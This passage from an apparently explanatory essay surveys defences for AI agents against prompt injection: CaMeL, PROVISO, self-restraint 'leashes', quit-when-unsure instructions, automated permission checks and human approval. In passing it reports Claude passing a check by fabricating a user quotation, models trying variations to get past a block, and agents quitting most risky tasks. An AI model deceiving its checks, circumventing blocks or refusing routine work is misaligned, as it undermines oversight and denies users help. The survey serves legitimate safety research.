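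Across 949 attack cases for each of five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no protection, 0.2 per cent when each agent had CaMeL separately, and never with the split orders. On the industrial tasks, splitting the orders lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average. The two strongest models barely needed the protection in this test, since without it attacks succeeded in 1.5 per cent of cases against Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5. But the attacks came from a published benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in a large public competition, where people could adapt their attacks, some succeeded against every leading model. A design that doesn't depend on the model's resistance is most useful against an attacker who keeps trying.

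### Learning which sources to trust

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep more of the agent's usefulness by learning to use provenance instead of imposing a fixed plan. It leaves the agent free to react to what it reads, and checks an action after the agent proposes it but before it runs. An action is admissible if information from the user and the developer permits its operation and its target, and if that information, together with what the agent reads, supports the remaining details. For example, a user might tell an agent to settle a bill by paying account B, and the bill might contain a line redirecting the money to account C. The agent may take the amount from the bill, but not the recipient.

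PROVISO estimates how good an action would be instead of applying this definition as a rule. It labels each piece of text by its source, and a small network learns from past outcomes to make the estimate. PROVISO then compares the proposed action with an alternative, which may be a refusal or another way of doing the task. When the alternative is a refusal, it blocks the action if the estimated probability of harm, p, exceeds a threshold that Yan and colleagues chose using examples set aside for tuning. This is Horvitz's approach with provenance as evidence for the estimate, so it can't give the kind of guarantee that CaMeL does.

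PROVISO did well on all four kinds of task that Yan and colleagues tried. Out of roughly 700 individual tool calls, it missed one unsafe call and blocked five harmless ones. In screening third-party add-ons for agents, it caught 83 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest. On AgentDojo, attackers achieved their goal in 0.28 per cent of cases, and the agent completed 85 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The adapted CaMeL completed far fewer of the same tasks, though the two tests used different set-ups.

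PROVISO's developers fitted it separately to each benchmark, using labelled examples from that benchmark, so anyone installing it in a new setting would need examples of good and bad actions there. They did not test it against attacks designed to defeat it. For AgentDojo, PROVISO tried two complete ways of doing each task in a copy of the environment before choosing one, which is possible in a simulation but not with a real bank. The outside text in that test wasn't labelled separately from the agent's own actions, so the result is weak evidence that provenance made the difference.

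A smaller experiment on payments is better evidence for that. When Yan and colleagues prevented the network from going back to its sources, its score for safe and useful payments fell from 88.5 to 78.5 per cent. The score fell 13 points more when the user's instruction and the outside text disagreed than when they agreed, as one would expect if the network was comparing the two.

### Models that stop or ask

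John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that models could restrict themselves, whereas CaMeL and PROVISO restrict a model from outside. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a short talk, Schulman worries that AI-run companies will outpace human-run ones, and that the same may happen with armies and governments, even if the AI does roughly what people intend. Schulman proposes a "leash" that the model itself enforces by asking a person for approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone.

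Instead of just pressing a button, the person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, so the AI might have to teach them the background and even give them a quiz. The person would still be approving an action the AI had already chosen, but this is a serious answer to approval fatigue. If each explanation and quiz took ten minutes, one person could get through only 48 decisions in an eight-hour day, so the definition of "consequential" would have to be narrow. A quiz can test whether someone has understood the AI's account, but not whether the account is fair.

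Schulman calls the idea deeply flawed and raises two objections. Companies would face pressure to drop the leash because it slows things down. Schulman considers it more serious that regulators would face pressure to extend the leash to work that AI should be allowed to do, and compares this to New York's subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. The leash's advantage is that work on it can start now, since people already want an assistant to ask before it spends their money or gives their password to another site.

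A simpler form of self-restraint is to stop when unsure. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models in 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and high stakes. In one example, a user asks an agent to let Alice Smith in for a delivery, but the agent may not have enough information to identify her. Some agents had ordinary instructions, some were told they could quit, and some were told to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information.

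Offering the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. The explicit orders raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Models varied widely in whether they followed the orders. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 per cent of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe.

The tiny loss of helpfulness is less impressive than it looks. Most of the agents already scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness, so they had little to lose by quitting. The judge was also one of the 12 language models being tested. All the tasks were risky by design, so the study doesn't show how often the same orders would make an agent quit safe, routine work. If it quit 72 per cent of ordinary requests, its operators would soon remove the orders.

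These agents were following a line in their instructions. Training could make the habit more dependable, and GPT-5's results give some reason for optimism. Without instructions to quit, it already scored 1.8 for safety, far above the other models. With them, it scored 2.1 and quit only 12 per cent of the tasks. It seems to have found safe ways to continue where other models could only quit. The study doesn't show whether this came from training in caution or from greater ability.

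Developers have also written such habits into the published rules that guide training. OpenAI's September 2025 Model Spec tells models to act within an agreed scope of autonomy and to control and communicate side effects. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks Claude not to take high-stakes autonomous actions that its principals "have prohibited or would prohibit if asked". Because the model must predict what its principals would prohibit, it can break the rule in good faith by guessing wrong. A model can also break the rule knowingly, as Claude did when it passed a check by making up a quotation from its user.

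Auto mode also depends on training. After a block, the agent is told to look for a safer route and not to work around the restriction. A model that ignored this instruction could try variations until one got past the check, which is partly why there are limits of three blocks in a row and twenty in a session. Self-restraint covers actions that the check's designers never thought of, but it offers the least assurance, because the model that might fail is also the one enforcing the rule.

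### Who settles what the user meant

All of these methods rely at some point on an interpretation of the user's request. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that only people can supply this interpretation. Some of what an agent needs to know isn't in the request, and no model can work out a fact it doesn't have. A user can also authorise too much by accident, for example by telling an agent to read a file and follow its instructions. If one model guards another, the same trick may fool both. With a rule such as "read only the files in this folder", the user states directly what they want, and ordinary software can enforce it.

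They also cite industry practice. Of 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 16 let users set boundaries, 15 asked for approval during the work and 14 let users write policies. None relied on a model that checks actions against the user's original request. This was modest evidence, because companies may keep people involved to shift blame as well as to improve safety. It is weaker now that Claude Code uses a model by default to judge whether the user authorised each risky step.

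The strongest evidence against Wang and colleagues is that people are bad at the checking they are asked to do. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Wang and colleagues answer the general worry about tired users by pointing to browser security warnings, which most people ignored until researchers redesigned them. Better prompts may well help, but they would have to improve people's checking a great deal to close the gap. The argument that both models can be fooled is also weaker against a check like auto mode's, which never receives the text that misled the agent.

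Anthropic's automated check began blocking actions that users wanted when it lost access to their messages, so even a good automated judge needs information that only the user can provide. Wang and colleagues cite work by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which letting agents ask clarifying questions improved their success on underspecified programming tasks by up to 74 per cent. They also mention AutoPermissions, a system that predicts users' approval decisions with 85.1 per cent accuracy. This is weak evidence for automation, because users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of prompts, and a program that always predicted "yes" would be more accurate there.

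Wang and colleagues are right that intentions have to come from people, but that doesn't mean people should inspect each action, which they do badly. Under one of their own suggestions, which separates these two jobs, the agent looks for ambiguities before it starts and asks about them while the user is still thinking about the task. It is harder to answer such a question without thinking than to approve a permission prompt, because the user has to supply a fact. Before cleaning up old branches, for example, the agent could ask whether to touch the shared server. A "no" would rule out half of the 16 possible meanings, including every one that could destroy a colleague's work.
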